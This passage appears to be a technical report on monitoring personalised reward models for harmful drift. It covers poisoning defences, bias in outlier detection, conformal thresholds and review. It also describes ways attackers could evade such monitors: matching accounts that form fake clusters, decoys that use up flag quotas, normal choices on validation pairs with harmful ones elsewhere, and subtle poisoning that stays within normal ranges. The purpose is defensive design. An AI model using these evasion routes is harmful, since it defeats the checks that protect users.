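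A provider could adapt this design to reward models by replacing the hidden goal with the personal component. Suppose a user's model shifts the score gap towards a pushy answer, relative to the population model, by 0.9 when the customer is short of money and by 0.2 when the customer isn't. The difference of 0.7 is specific to vulnerability. A general taste for forceful advice would shift both gaps about equally, so the difference would be near zero.

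The provider can also ask users again some days later whether an answer served them well. That could reveal messages they regret sending, but users who still hold a false belief would probably approve of the answer again. The provider therefore needs to check factual claims in answers even when users are satisfied.

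## Studies of detectors that mistake minorities for attackers

A provider may also want to flag any user whose model is unusual, in case the probe pairs miss something. Banks look for fraud and network operators for intrusions in much the same way. But these detectors measure rarity, so they can also flag members of small groups, who are rare by definition.

### Why scores rise as a group shrinks

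In the earlier example, the population model was 0.54 away from a minority of 10%. If the two groups were the same size, it would be 0.30 away from each. The minority's distance therefore nearly doubles when its share falls from 50% to 10%, even though nobody's preferences change. The disagreement score weights reversals by consensus, which helps only people who differ from the majority on contested pairs.

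Many outlier detectors also tend to flag members of minority groups. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The rebuilding error is the record's outlier score. The network learns to rebuild common patterns best because they make up most of its training data. In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) simulated two groups of equal size and then made one of them smaller. As that group shrank, its outlier scores rose and the detector flagged its members more often relative to the larger group.

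Nearest-neighbour detectors flag a record if its surroundings are much sparser than those of its neighbours. In *Fair Outlier Detection*, P and Abraham (2020) explain that members of a small group often look isolated because many of their neighbours come from other groups and are less similar to them. But a small group whose members are tightly clustered can escape notice, and so could a set of attackers who make nearly identical choices.

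P and Abraham correct for this by shrinking the distances of records surrounded by other groups. The correction is proportional to the share of the data that the record's own group makes up. Other things being equal, a 1% group gets one twenty-fifth of the correction that a 25% group gets, so members of the smallest groups benefit least.

### Equal flag rates in FairOD

Shekhar and colleagues' detector, FairOD, adds two penalties to an autoencoder's training. One penalises correlation between outlier scores and group membership. The other penalises changes to the order in which the ordinary detector ranks people within each group. Without the second penalty, the detector could equalise flag rates by flagging people at random. Training FairOD requires each person's group label, but scoring new people does not.

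In the table, each pair of flag rates gives the larger group first. The AUC columns are for true outliers in the smaller group.

| Data | Smaller group | Flagged by ordinary detector | Flagged by FairOD | AUC, ordinary | AUC, FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 2.6% / 12.8% | 5.0% / 5.0% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Tweets | African-American dialect | 3.7% / 10.2% | 4.9% / 5.3% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
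| Credit card clients | Aged 25 or under | 4.5% / 6.4% | 4.7% / 6.6% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Census incomes | Women | 3.6% / 4.3% | 5.0% / 5.1% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

FairOD weakened detection only slightly. The clearest loss was in the simulated data, where average precision, which is higher when a detector ranks true outliers near the top, fell from 0.88 to 0.82 for the larger group but rose from 0.58 to 0.76 for the smaller one. In the credit data, FairOD left the gap between age groups almost unchanged. On the tweets, both detectors were barely better than guessing, so FairOD mainly spread mistaken flags more evenly.

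Equal flag rates were also the right target by design, because about 5% of each group were true outliers. Suppose instead that 1% of the majority and 4% of a minority have harmful models, and that a detector catches all of them while flagging 5% of each group. It then wrongly flags about 4% of the majority users with harmless models, but only about 1% of the minority users with harmless models. Equal flag rates can't give equal false alarm rates unless harmful models are equally common in both groups.

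### Poisoned updates in federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting anyone's data. A server sends the current model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates into the next version. Since a malicious client can return a poisoned update, researchers have proposed alternatives to plain averaging. Krum discards updates that are far from their nearest neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each weight, and the median keeps only the middle value.

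In federated learning, a client's update is like a user's adapter: both are changes to a shared model, fitted to one party's data, and somebody has to decide whether an unusual change is an attack. But a federated server makes that decision to protect the shared model, and a client whose update it rejects can still use that model.

A provider of personalised reward models must decide both whether a user's choices should influence the population model and whether the user's own model is fit to use. Rejecting an honest user's model takes away their personalisation, but a harmful model can hurt its own user even if it never affects the population model. The provider can read the recorded choices, while a federated server typically receives only the updates.

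Defences based on rarity can seriously harm small groups. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these defences with plain averaging in an image-classification experiment. Using the median instead of the average raised overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy for the worst-served group by 23.7 points. A provider that monitored only overall accuracy would have missed this harm.

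Rance and Svoboda (2025) constructed a minimal case in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* with six clients, all honest. One client held a kind of input that the other five lacked. With plain averaging, the shared model was right on everything. With Krum or the trimmed mean, its accuracy fell to 50% on that client's data but stayed at 100% on the others'. The effect was much milder on real census data, where Krum widened the accuracy gap between common and uncommon groups by about 0.5 percentage points and the trimmed mean by about 2.

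Rance and Svoboda also argue that no detector can solve this from the updates alone, because the same update can be honest or malicious depending on what the shared model is supposed to do. A detector without this information has to treat both cases alike, so it will sometimes reject an honest client or accept an attack. A provider with probe pairs knows part of the goal, at least on safety, which weakens the argument there. The argument still applies to matters of taste, where no agreed answer exists.

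### Comparing each user with similar users

Another approach is to judge a client against the clients most like it. One experiment in federated learning tested three versions:

- Clients declare attributes such as sex or ethnicity and form clusters of at least k members. The server discards updates that are unusual within their own cluster.
- The server fits a mixture of bell curves to the updates and discards those that are unlikely under all of them.
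- The server looks for dense regions of updates and discards isolated ones.

The researchers used public data on census incomes, Olympic athletes and a bank's marketing calls. In the census experiment, 30 clients held records of non-Black people and 19 held records of Black people. One attacker relabelled low-income Black people as high-income.

All three methods wrongly discarded fewer minority updates than a standard detector based on distance from the average update, and declared attributes worked best. Accuracy was similar or slightly better. The attacker's client had lower accuracy than the honest ones, which suggests that the shared model didn't learn the false labels, though a single attacker among 50 clients might have had little influence anyway.

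The experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. The minority made up 38% of the clients, so it was not rare. Its 19 clients held 1,500 records each, or 28,500 in total, but the dataset contained only 4,228 Black people. The researchers must have used each record about seven times on average, so the minority clients probably resembled one another far more than real people would. The other two datasets have the same problem. The attacker also had no accomplices to form a cluster with.

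A provider could apply the idea to users' deviations in a shared-basis reward model. Suppose users who like plain sentences have an average deviation of (−0.5, 0.5), and the two partial scores vary equally and independently across answers. The earlier user with deviation (−0.4, 0.6) is 0.72 from the population model but only 0.14 from this group. A user with the opposite deviation, (0.4, −0.6), is equally far from the population model but 1.42 from the group. If no other group is nearby, the detector clears the first user and flags the second.

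On the earlier probe pair, however, the first user's model had moved towards the dangerous answer and the second user's away from it. Finding similar users makes a preference less likely to be noise or the work of a lone attacker, but the preference may still be unsafe.

The provider should leave the user out when it calculates the group's average. In a group of three, each member's deviation counts for a third of the average, so an outlier would look closer to the rest of the group than it is.

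### Hard examples can be minorities or poison

Some training methods are meant to help minorities by giving extra weight to examples that a model handles poorly. Just Train Twice, one of the methods that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested, trains a first model, collects the examples it gets wrong and repeats them many times when training a second. This can raise accuracy for small groups without anyone having to label the groups.

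Poisoned examples are hard too. The researchers put a white square on some photographs of birds and mislabelled them, so that the model would learn to misclassify any photograph with the square. Just Train Twice gave extra weight to 98.5% of the poisoned photographs, 94.6% of the rarest legitimate group and 5% of the common groups. On a larger dataset of faces, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept poisoned photographs out of the examples given extra weight.

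Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling also gives extra weight to users whose preferences it predicts badly. Nobody seems to have tested it with poisoned users, but it could plausibly fail in the same way.

EPIC, a defence that discards examples whose training signals are isolated from the rest, removed poisoned examples and examples from the rarest group at similar rates. On the face data, the group with the lowest accuracy scored 40.5% under standard EPIC and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from removing minority examples. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases.

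Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a theorem about the overlap between poisoned and minority examples in problems with two classes. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 95% in the group it predicts best and 40% in a minority group. An attacker copies examples from the first group and flips their labels, so the model gives the false labels a probability of only 5%. The poisoned examples are then harder for the model than the minority examples, so a method that amplifies every example above some level of difficulty can't amplify the minority examples without also amplifying the poison.

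The guarantee for individual examples requires the model's confidence to vary very little within each group. To be 95% sure that a minority example has a lower loss than a poisoned one, the standard deviation would have to be under 3 percentage points, which seems unrealistic. The theorem also doesn't show that minority and poisoned examples are inseparable, because if poisoned examples were always harder, a method could discard the hardest examples and amplify the next hardest. The experiments are better evidence that the two kinds of example overlap in practice.

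The researchers then combined the methods on the bird photographs. EPIC marked suspected poison, and Just Train Twice amplified only the hard examples that EPIC had not marked. The longer EPIC ran, the more examples it marked.

| EPIC's stopping point | Accuracy for worst-served group | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% |
| Epoch 3 | 76.5% | 14.8% |
| Epoch 5 | 73.4% | 6.7% |
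| Epoch 7 | 42.3% | 0.9% |
| Ideal version that marks only poison | 81.4% | 0.5% |

Almost completely stopping the attack lowered the worst-served group's score by more than 35 points. The ideal version did well on both measures, so a provider can protect minorities and block attackers if it can tell them apart. Combining two methods that both look for hard examples adds no information that would distinguish the two groups.

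### Judging an update by its effect

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, supply some of the missing information with a small labelled validation set on the server. For each class, the server compares a client's loss with the average over clients and gives a score of

m × 3 × (average loss − client's loss) / typical deviation + 9.

The multiplier m is normally 1. If the shared model does badly on a class, m increases to the ratio of that class's loss to the overall average, raised to a power that starts at 3. A client one typical deviation better than average scores 12 on an ordinary class, but 33 on a class with twice the usual loss. A client three deviations worse than average scores 0 on an ordinary class. The server adds up each client's scores, including one for overall loss, and weights the client's update by the total.

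An unusual client can therefore gain influence by improving the model's weak areas. On a handwriting dataset, accuracy on lower-case letters, the rarest class group, rose from 32% with plain averaging to 53%. Training also succeeded when 80% of clients were malicious. In another test, about ten validation images per class were enough to block the attacks.

In a third test, on income data, the share of true positives found in under-represented groups rose from 19% to 50%. To achieve this, the researchers added a score for each group's results, which required group labels in the validation data.

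Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that colluding clients could distort the averages on which the scores depend, but consider this mostly irrelevant for classification because the losses are limited. The Bradley-Terry loss, however, has no upper limit. A reward model that puts the wrong answer ahead by 50 points has a loss of 50 on that pair, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both answers equally. A provider that adapts FedVal should cap the loss or replace it with a count of correctly ranked pairs.

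Rance and Svoboda tested a simpler rule, which rejects clients that make the shared model's accuracy less even. An attack designed to make the model accurate on some image classes and poor on others widened the accuracy gap by 85 points without a defence, about 6 with Krum and 0.3 with the new rule. But the rule also rejected an honest client in a second minimal case, because that client's rare data made accuracy less even at first and would have helped only later. This problem should matter less for a personal component, because the provider can finish fitting it before running any tests.

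Effect-based tests can also catch attacks that don't look unusual. *Fairis* (2026) explains that an attacker can make a model unfair while barely changing its overall accuracy, so the poisoned update falls within the normal range of honest ones. It weights updates by a fairness score instead of distance. Krum may therefore do well against Rance and Svoboda's blunt attack but miss a subtler one.

### What each remedy needs and how attackers could exploit it

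Comparing users with their nearest group requires enough similar users and a reliable way to find them. Fitted components may be too noisy for this, and asking people to declare a disability or ethnicity raises privacy concerns. An attacker can also create a group by opening several accounts and making matching choices on each. In the federated experiment, accuracy was best with a minimum cluster size of three, and three accomplices could form a cluster that size by themselves. Requiring larger groups or older accounts would make such attacks harder, but it would also exclude newcomers and people with very rare tastes.

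Judging users' choices by their effect on the model requires validation pairs with trustworthy answers. For safety, the provider can use probe pairs whose correct ranking is agreed. For taste, it needs choices from the minorities it wants to protect, or a harmless preference, such as a dislike of tables, will count as damage. An attacker could make ordinary choices on subjects the validation pairs cover and harmful ones elsewhere, so the provider should keep the pairs secret and replace them regularly.

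Equalising false alarms across groups requires knowing which group each user belongs to and having reviewed cases that show which alarms were false. It spreads errors more fairly but doesn't make the detector better at recognising harm. If the provider uses group-specific cut-offs, an attacker could claim to belong to the group with the most lenient one. An attacker can also exploit a fixed flag rate with decoys. If the detector flags 5% of a group of 400, twenty fake accounts with extreme choices could use up all twenty flags and leave the real attack unnoticed.

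Decisions about a user's own model are best made by judging effects, because this tests for harm directly. Rarity can help decide whose model to examine first, as long as the examination has no consequences for the user.

The provider can also limit every account's influence on the population model without deciding who is an attacker. A cap on comparisons, for example, treats the screen-reader user exactly like everyone else. If each account can contribute at most 200 comparisons, an attacker with 20,000 has to open 100 accounts to have the same effect. Federated servers similarly limit the size of each update, though Valadi and colleagues note that attacks can still do considerable damage when this is the only defence.

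## Setting thresholds

Limiting each account's influence protects the population model, but the provider still needs a cut-off for each signal to decide when one user's own model needs attention. Choosing cut-offs by a false alarm rate that sounds low, such as 2%, works badly because harmful drift is rare.

### Why a low false alarm rate isn't low enough

A hypothetical provider has a million users. The models of 5,000 users have drifted harmfully, 100,000 users hold legitimate minority preferences, and the other 895,000 have ordinary tastes. The provider flags models that disagree too often with the population model, then runs safety probes on the flagged models.

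| Group | Users | Flagged for disagreement | Also fail the safety probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drift | 5,000 | 4,000 (80%) | 3,600 (90% of those flagged) |
| Minority preferences | 100,000 | 15,000 (15%) | 300 (2%) |
| Everyone else | 895,000 | 17,900 (2%) | 358 (2%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 36,900 | 4,258 |

The disagreement test catches four fifths of the harmful models and flags only 3.3% of harmless users, but harmful models are so rare that just 11% of its flags are correct. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be in computer security for the same reason. Minority users make up 10% of the population but 46% of the false alarms.

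There are 199 harmless models for every harmful one. For nine flags in ten to be correct, a test must therefore be about 1,800 times as likely to flag a harmful model as a harmless one. The disagreement test is 24 times as likely to do so. Adding the probes raises the ratio to about 1,100 and the share of correct flags to 85%, but the share of harmful models detected falls from 80% to 72%.

The 85% accuracy of the remaining flags depends on minority users failing the probes no more often than anyone else. If 20% of the flagged minority users fail, perhaps because the probe pairs are badly matched and a preference for plain prose is mistaken for a preference for dangerous content, 3,000 of them stay flagged instead of 300. Only 52% of the remaining flags are then correct, and minority users make up 89% of the false alarms.

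The disagreement test also discards 1,000 harmful models before anyone tests them for harm. Where probes take little compute, as they do for shared-basis models, the provider can skip the disagreement test and probe every model. But with the same 90% detection rate and 2% false alarm rate, probes alone would flag 4,500 harmful models and 19,900 harmless ones, so only 18% of flags would be correct. To match the two-stage result, the probes' false alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%.

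### The signal when nothing is wrong

To set such a strict cut-off, the provider has to know how the signal behaves among harmless users, including its rare extremes. It can build this null distribution from a reference sample:

1. Draw users at random, review them and remove any whose models have drifted harmfully. Keep people with minority preferences.
2. From each reference user's record, sample as many comparisons as the user under test has made, taking whole conversations at a time.
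3. Refit the personal component on that sample, with the shared parts frozen.
4. Compute the signal against the same version of the population model.

Without matching the number of comparisons, the provider would flag many newcomers simply for being new.

Extreme values can occur even when personal components carry no useful information. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one version of their model with a single partial score, so each user's model could only rescale the population's ranking or reverse it. In 13 of 1,000 fits, it reversed the ranking, giving a disagreement rate of 100%. A few of those users may really have had opposite tastes, but the personal components didn't improve predictions overall. At 13 per 1,000, a million users would have 13,000 reversed models, more than twice the number with harmful drift in the example.

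Removing harmful models from the reference sample also matters. A random sample of 2,000 users' models would include about ten harmful ones, probably with scores near the top of the distribution, and these would make other harmful models look normal. Reviewers should therefore check the highest-scoring models most carefully.

Using one refit per reference user is safer than refitting each user 100 times and counting every refit as a separate observation. Those 100 refits share one person's tastes, so they contain far less information than fits for 100 different people. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, also caution that scores from resampled fits don't automatically keep the guarantees described below.

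### Turning a signal into a p-value

Let n be the number of reference users. The conformal p-value of a user's signal is

p = (1 + number of reference signals at least as large) / (n + 1).

Suppose a new user's model, fitted to 15 comparisons, disagrees with the population model on 30% of pairs. If 399 of 1,999 reference refits at that sample size disagree on at least 30%, then p = 400/2,000 = 0.20, which is unremarkable. For a user with 300 comparisons and the same 30% disagreement, perhaps only three refits reach that rate, so p = 4/2,000 = 0.002.

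The method makes no assumption about the shape of the signal's distribution. If the user is harmless and comparable to the reference users, their signal is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. The p-value is still valid when there are ties, but it is coarser. A count of reversed probe pairs produces many ties, so the average shift in score gaps is a better signal here.

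This 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the reference samples the provider might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how far the rate for a single sample can differ from that average. With 1,600 reference users and a cut-off of 0.01, the true false alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.25 percentage points. Among a million harmless users, one standard deviation is about 2,500 false alarms more or fewer than planned.

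Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference samples, such as 90%. With 1,000 reference users, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The adjustment greatly reduces detection when the sample is small. In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations, it cut the share of outliers found from 56% to 0.1% with 1,000 reference points, but only from 61% to 48% with 5,000. A provider that wants the stronger guarantee should collect a larger reference sample first.

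### Limiting the share of false flags

A cut-off of 0.01 still produces up to 10,000 false alarms among a million harmless users. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false, called the false discovery rate. For m users and a target rate α:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
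3. Flag the users with the k smallest p-values.

With α = 10% and a million users, flagging 5,000 of them requires each to have a p-value of at most 0.0005. The p-values aren't independent, because they are all computed from the same reference sample, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a small reference sample can make detection nearly impossible. If m₁ users have harmful models and a perfect detector puts all of them above every reference user, they can trigger flags by themselves only when

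n + 1 ≥ m / (α · m₁).

In the example, this is 1,000,000 / (0.1 × 5,000) = 2,000, so the provider needs at least 1,999 reference users for each sample size it tests. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated batches of 1,000 with the same 0.5% rate of outliers. Even a perfect detector found only 3.1% of the outliers with 1,000 reference points, but found all of them with 1,999.

Real detectors do worse. In the same simulations, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 found 18% of outliers with 2,500 reference points, and would have found only 45% even if the null distribution had been known exactly. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most outliers because AUC averages over all cut-offs, while detecting rare harm requires separation at the most extreme ones.

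Under this guarantee, a flag counts as false only if the user comes from the reference population. If the reference sample left out people with minority preferences, flagging the screen-reader user would count as a true discovery, and the provider could report a 10% false discovery rate even though nearly all the users it flagged were harmless. The reference sample should therefore include minority users, and the signal should be a shift towards dangerous answers on the probes instead of overall disagreement.

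The false discovery rate is an average, so the share of false flags in one month's batch can exceed it. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops limits on the actual share. The reference sample may also differ from current users, for example by containing too many English speakers. The provider can give under-represented reference users more weight, but the procedure's guarantee then no longer holds exactly. *Almost Controlled* (2026) found a case in which a nominal 10% rate became 11.1%, and badly estimated weights could easily cause a larger excess.

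### Checking again every week

A provider will want to repeat the test as users make new choices. If each weekly test had an independent 1% chance of falsely flagging a harmless user, that user would have a 41% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. Real tests reuse much of the same data, so the yearly chance would be lower, but still well above 1%.

E-values solve this problem by accumulating evidence in a way that allows repeated checks. An e-process is a running score that is never negative. If nothing is wrong, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the provider stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that rejecting when the score reaches 1/α limits the false alarm rate to α, so the cut-off is 20 for α = 5%. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) gives the equivalent p-value at time t as 1 divided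 by the highest score so far, capped at 1.

Suppose the provider scores 40 new probe pairs each week and accepts a reversal rate of up to 5%. To detect a rate of 20%, it multiplies the running score by 0.20/0.05 = 4 for each reversed pair and by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 for each unreversed pair. At exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 = 1, as required. A model that reverses 8 of its first 40 pairs gets a score of about 270, while one that reverses 2 gets 0.02. The pairs must be new each week because rescoring old ones would count the same evidence twice.

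A long clean record creates a difficulty. After half a year of good results, the running score is so close to zero that a model which then goes wrong could take months to trigger an alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, study scores that avoid this, called e-detectors. One version is

M_t = max(M_{t−1}, 1) × L_t,

where L_t is the product of this week's factors. The score effectively restarts from 1 whenever it falls below that level, so a clean past can't hide a recent change.

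The price is that chance alone can eventually push the score over any fixed cut-off. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that if no model ever goes wrong, the first alarm is bound to be false. A provider that acts at that moment has a false discovery rate of 100%, however long it waited. They therefore allow for the length of monitoring. For K users, H checks and a target rate q, the provider flags the r users with the highest scores, for the largest r at which all of them reach

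K·H / (q·r).

For a million users, 52 weekly checks and q = 10%, the cut-off is 104,000 if 5,000 users reach it and 520 million if only one does. Because the evidence multiplies with each new pair, a model with a 20% reversal rate needs only about 83 new pairs on average to reach the lower cut-off and 144 to reach the higher one. At 40 pairs a week, that takes three or four weeks. The method also allows users' results to depend on one another, which is useful because everyone's model is tested on the same pairs.

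An ordinary p-value is usually more powerful for a single test whose timing is fixed in advance. Accounts that join one at a time need a different correction. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) explains that standard conformal p-values don't suit tests that arrive in sequence, and proposes updating the reference sample as testing proceeds.

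### One cut-off or several

A single global cut-off can satisfy every guarantee above and still treat groups unequally. In the example, the disagreement test flags 3.3% of harmless users overall, but 15% of those in the minority and 2% of the rest.

Group-specific cut-offs compare each user only with reference users from the same group. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) describes the same approach for prediction sets, with a separate guarantee for each group. If both groups had a false alarm rate of 3.3%, the minority's false alarms would fall from 15,000 to about 3,300 and everyone else's would rise from 17,900 to about 29,600, so the total would stay the same. The minority's cut-off would be higher, which would also make real drift in their models harder to detect.

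Category-specific cut-offs vary by the subject of the answer instead of by person. The provider sets one cut-off for self-harm probes and another for weapons probes, each from its own null distribution, and none for formatting.

| Cut-off | Who bears the errors | Data needed | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Minority users, through false alarms | One reference sample | Low |
| Group-specific | All groups face equal false alarm rates, but drift in minority users' models is easier to miss | A reference sample for each group and a label for each user | High |
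| Category-specific | People with legitimate reasons to ask about a sensitive subject | Probe pairs and a null distribution for each category | Low, since nobody needs a group label |

Group-specific cut-offs work worst for the smallest groups. In a group with 50 reference users, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a cut-off of 0.01 would never flag anyone, and a looser one would be unreliable. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) found that calibrating groups separately widened the gap between subgroups in one model's survey predictions by 1.3 percentage points. It recommends checking each group's results and comparing them with those from a compromise between group and global calibration.

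Separate cut-offs have theoretical support. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) shows that group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to meet a fairness constraint. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) objects that equal false positive rates aren't in themselves a measure of fairness, but it accepts different thresholds when a mistake harms one group more than another. That is plausibly the case here, because wrongly resetting a model changes little for someone with ordinary tastes but gives the screen-reader user tables in every answer.

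But labels have serious drawbacks. A list of users who rely on screen readers identifies people who are probably blind, whether they declared their screen reader use or the provider inferred it from their choices. Shekhar and colleagues add that using a protected characteristic to make the decision itself is unlawful in several important settings.

Category-specific cut-offs on safety probes seem to be the best default. The provider can still check for unequal treatment by asking a few thousand volunteers for group labels and using the labels only to measure false alarm rates. About 800 volunteers from a group are enough to measure a 2% rate to within one percentage point. If the rate is much higher for one group, the first remedy is to correct the probe pairs that its members fail.

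Testing each category separately also multiplies the number of tests. Eight categories and a million users give eight million p-values. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure should cover them all together, because otherwise a harmless user has eight chances of a false alarm.

### Matching the response to the evidence

How much evidence the provider needs depends on what it will do next. If a wrong intervention costs the user C_wrong and leaving a harmful model alone costs C_missed, intervening is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds

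C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed).

Suppose missing a harmful model carries a loss of 4 units, and wrongly disabling personalisation in one category carries a loss of 1. The provider should then disable it only when the probability of harm is above 20%. Asking the user for ten more comparisons carries a loss of perhaps 0.05, so it is justified when the probability is just over 1%. In the example, a disagreement flag alone means an 11% probability of harm, which is high enough to ask questions and run probes but not to change the user's model. If the user also fails the probes, the probability rises to 85%, or 52% in the less favourable case, and either is high enough to disable personalisation in that category.

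These probabilities are averages over everyone flagged. In the less favourable case, most wrong interventions would affect minority users, who also lose the most from them. The provider should therefore estimate C_wrong for those users rather than for a typical user.

When the user's weights are uncertain, the right response is to collect more feedback, and there is a precedent in computer security for waiting until it arrives. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers, and that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Waiting is appropriate when the personalised and population models disagree about style, but a personalised model that ranks dangerous answers about self-harm highest needs a temporary safeguard immediately.

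### Shrinking the personal component

When a user's component predicts their choices no better than a stranger's does, the provider can shrink it towards the population model. It multiplies the deviation by a number s between 0 and 1:

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)·V(w + s·d_u).

At s = 1 the user keeps their full personal component, and at s = 0 they get the population model. For the earlier user with deviation (−0.4, 0.6), the population model put answer A ahead of B by 0.25 and the deviation changed the gap by −0.66, so with shrinkage the gap is 0.25 − 0.66s. At s = 0.5 it is −0.08, and the model still ranks B first, as the user prefers. At s = 0.3 it is +0.05, and the model ranks A first. If A has a table and B is in plain sentences, any s below 0.38 makes the model rank the table first against the user's preference, even when the personal component isn't zero.

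The usual statistical method makes s depend on how much data the user has supplied. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the standard formula as a weighted average of a person's own estimate and the population mean. For a single weight, and approximately for choice data, it amounts to

s = n / (n + σ²/τ²),

where n is now the user's number of comparisons, σ² is the noise in each one and τ² is how much the weight varies between people. If σ²/τ² is 20 for both weights, s is 0.23 after 6 comparisons, 0.50 after 20 and 0.94 after 300. The user above would need 13 comparisons before the model ranked B first.

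The formula protects most newcomers from noise, but it is slow to recognise rare tastes. When nearly everyone agrees, τ² is small and the pull towards the average is strong. If σ²/τ² were 100 instead of 20, the same user would need 61 comparisons.

Liu and Zhang report results that may reflect this problem. They predicted 98 shoppers' choices among four yogurt brands and compared the standard shrinkage method with a pretrained model that doesn't assume a bell-shaped population. For shoppers with 11 to 20 recorded purchases, shrinkage predicted 69% of later choices correctly and the pretrained model 80%. For those with 5 to 10 purchases, shrinkage did better, with 62% correct against 57%.

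Liu and Zhang attribute the advantage in the middle range to shrinkage distorting estimates for atypical consumers. Five shoppers accounted for about 91% of the difference in their main measure of fit, which would make sense if shrinkage gave poor estimates for a few unusual people. But they don't show that those five had unusual tastes, and the two methods differ in other ways.

One remedy is to shrink each user's estimated preferences towards those of the nearest group of similar people. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes the population as a mixture of several preference patterns. It uses this mixture to help choose questions for a new user only while the mixture predicts earlier users' choices better than learning from each user alone. The estimate for the screen-reader user could then start close to those for other people who dislike tables.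 In the yogurt data, however, a mixture did slightly worse than a single average, perhaps because 98 shoppers are too few to identify the groups.

Shrinkage is also a poor safety tool. Suppose that on one probe pair the population model scores the dangerous answer 0.3 below the safe one, and the same user's full deviation raises its relative score by 0.92. The safe answer ranks first only if s is below 0.33, but keeping the user's preference for plain sentences requires s above 0.38, so no single value of s does both.

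### Disabling one category and sending cases to review

The provider can avoid this conflict by using a different s for each category. With s = 0 for self-harm and s = 1 elsewhere, the population model ranks answers about self-harm, and the user still gets plain sentences everywhere else. The provider must first check that the population model passes the self-harm probes. It also needs a classifier to recognise self-harm prompts, and classification mistakes will affect harmless requests. Someone who asks how to support a depressed friend might get tables again, so the provider should keep harmless formatting preferences active for self-harm prompts where the design allows it.

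Human review suits any action that affects the whole account and cases that the probes can't settle, such as the crime novelist whose model favours violent scenes. Reviewers should see the failed probe pairs and the size of the shift before they see any private conversations. At 15 minutes each, the 36,900 disagreement flags would take about 9,200 hours to review, and the 4,258 that remain after the probes would take about 1,100.

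The provider should send the user a notice that names the affected category, explains what changed and offers an appeal to a person who didn't make the original decision. A notice that reads "we adjusted your experience" gives the screen-reader user nothing to contest. If an appeal succeeds, the provider should restore the old component, so it has to keep a copy. It should also check the probe pair that caused the mistake, since other users may have failed it for the same reason.

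Reviewed cases are biased data for the next detector. Shekhar and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a group flagged too often supplies too many of the labelled examples, which leads to more flags. Each new reference sample should therefore be drawn at random from users.

The provider also learns little about missed harm from reviews and appeals. In the example, 1,400 users with harmful models go undetected. That is about one in 700 of the users without a final flag, so randomly reviewing 1,000 unflagged users would find only one or two. To estimate the detection rate, the provider can add simulated users with known harmful preferences and count how many it catches, though the result applies only to the kinds of drift it simulates.
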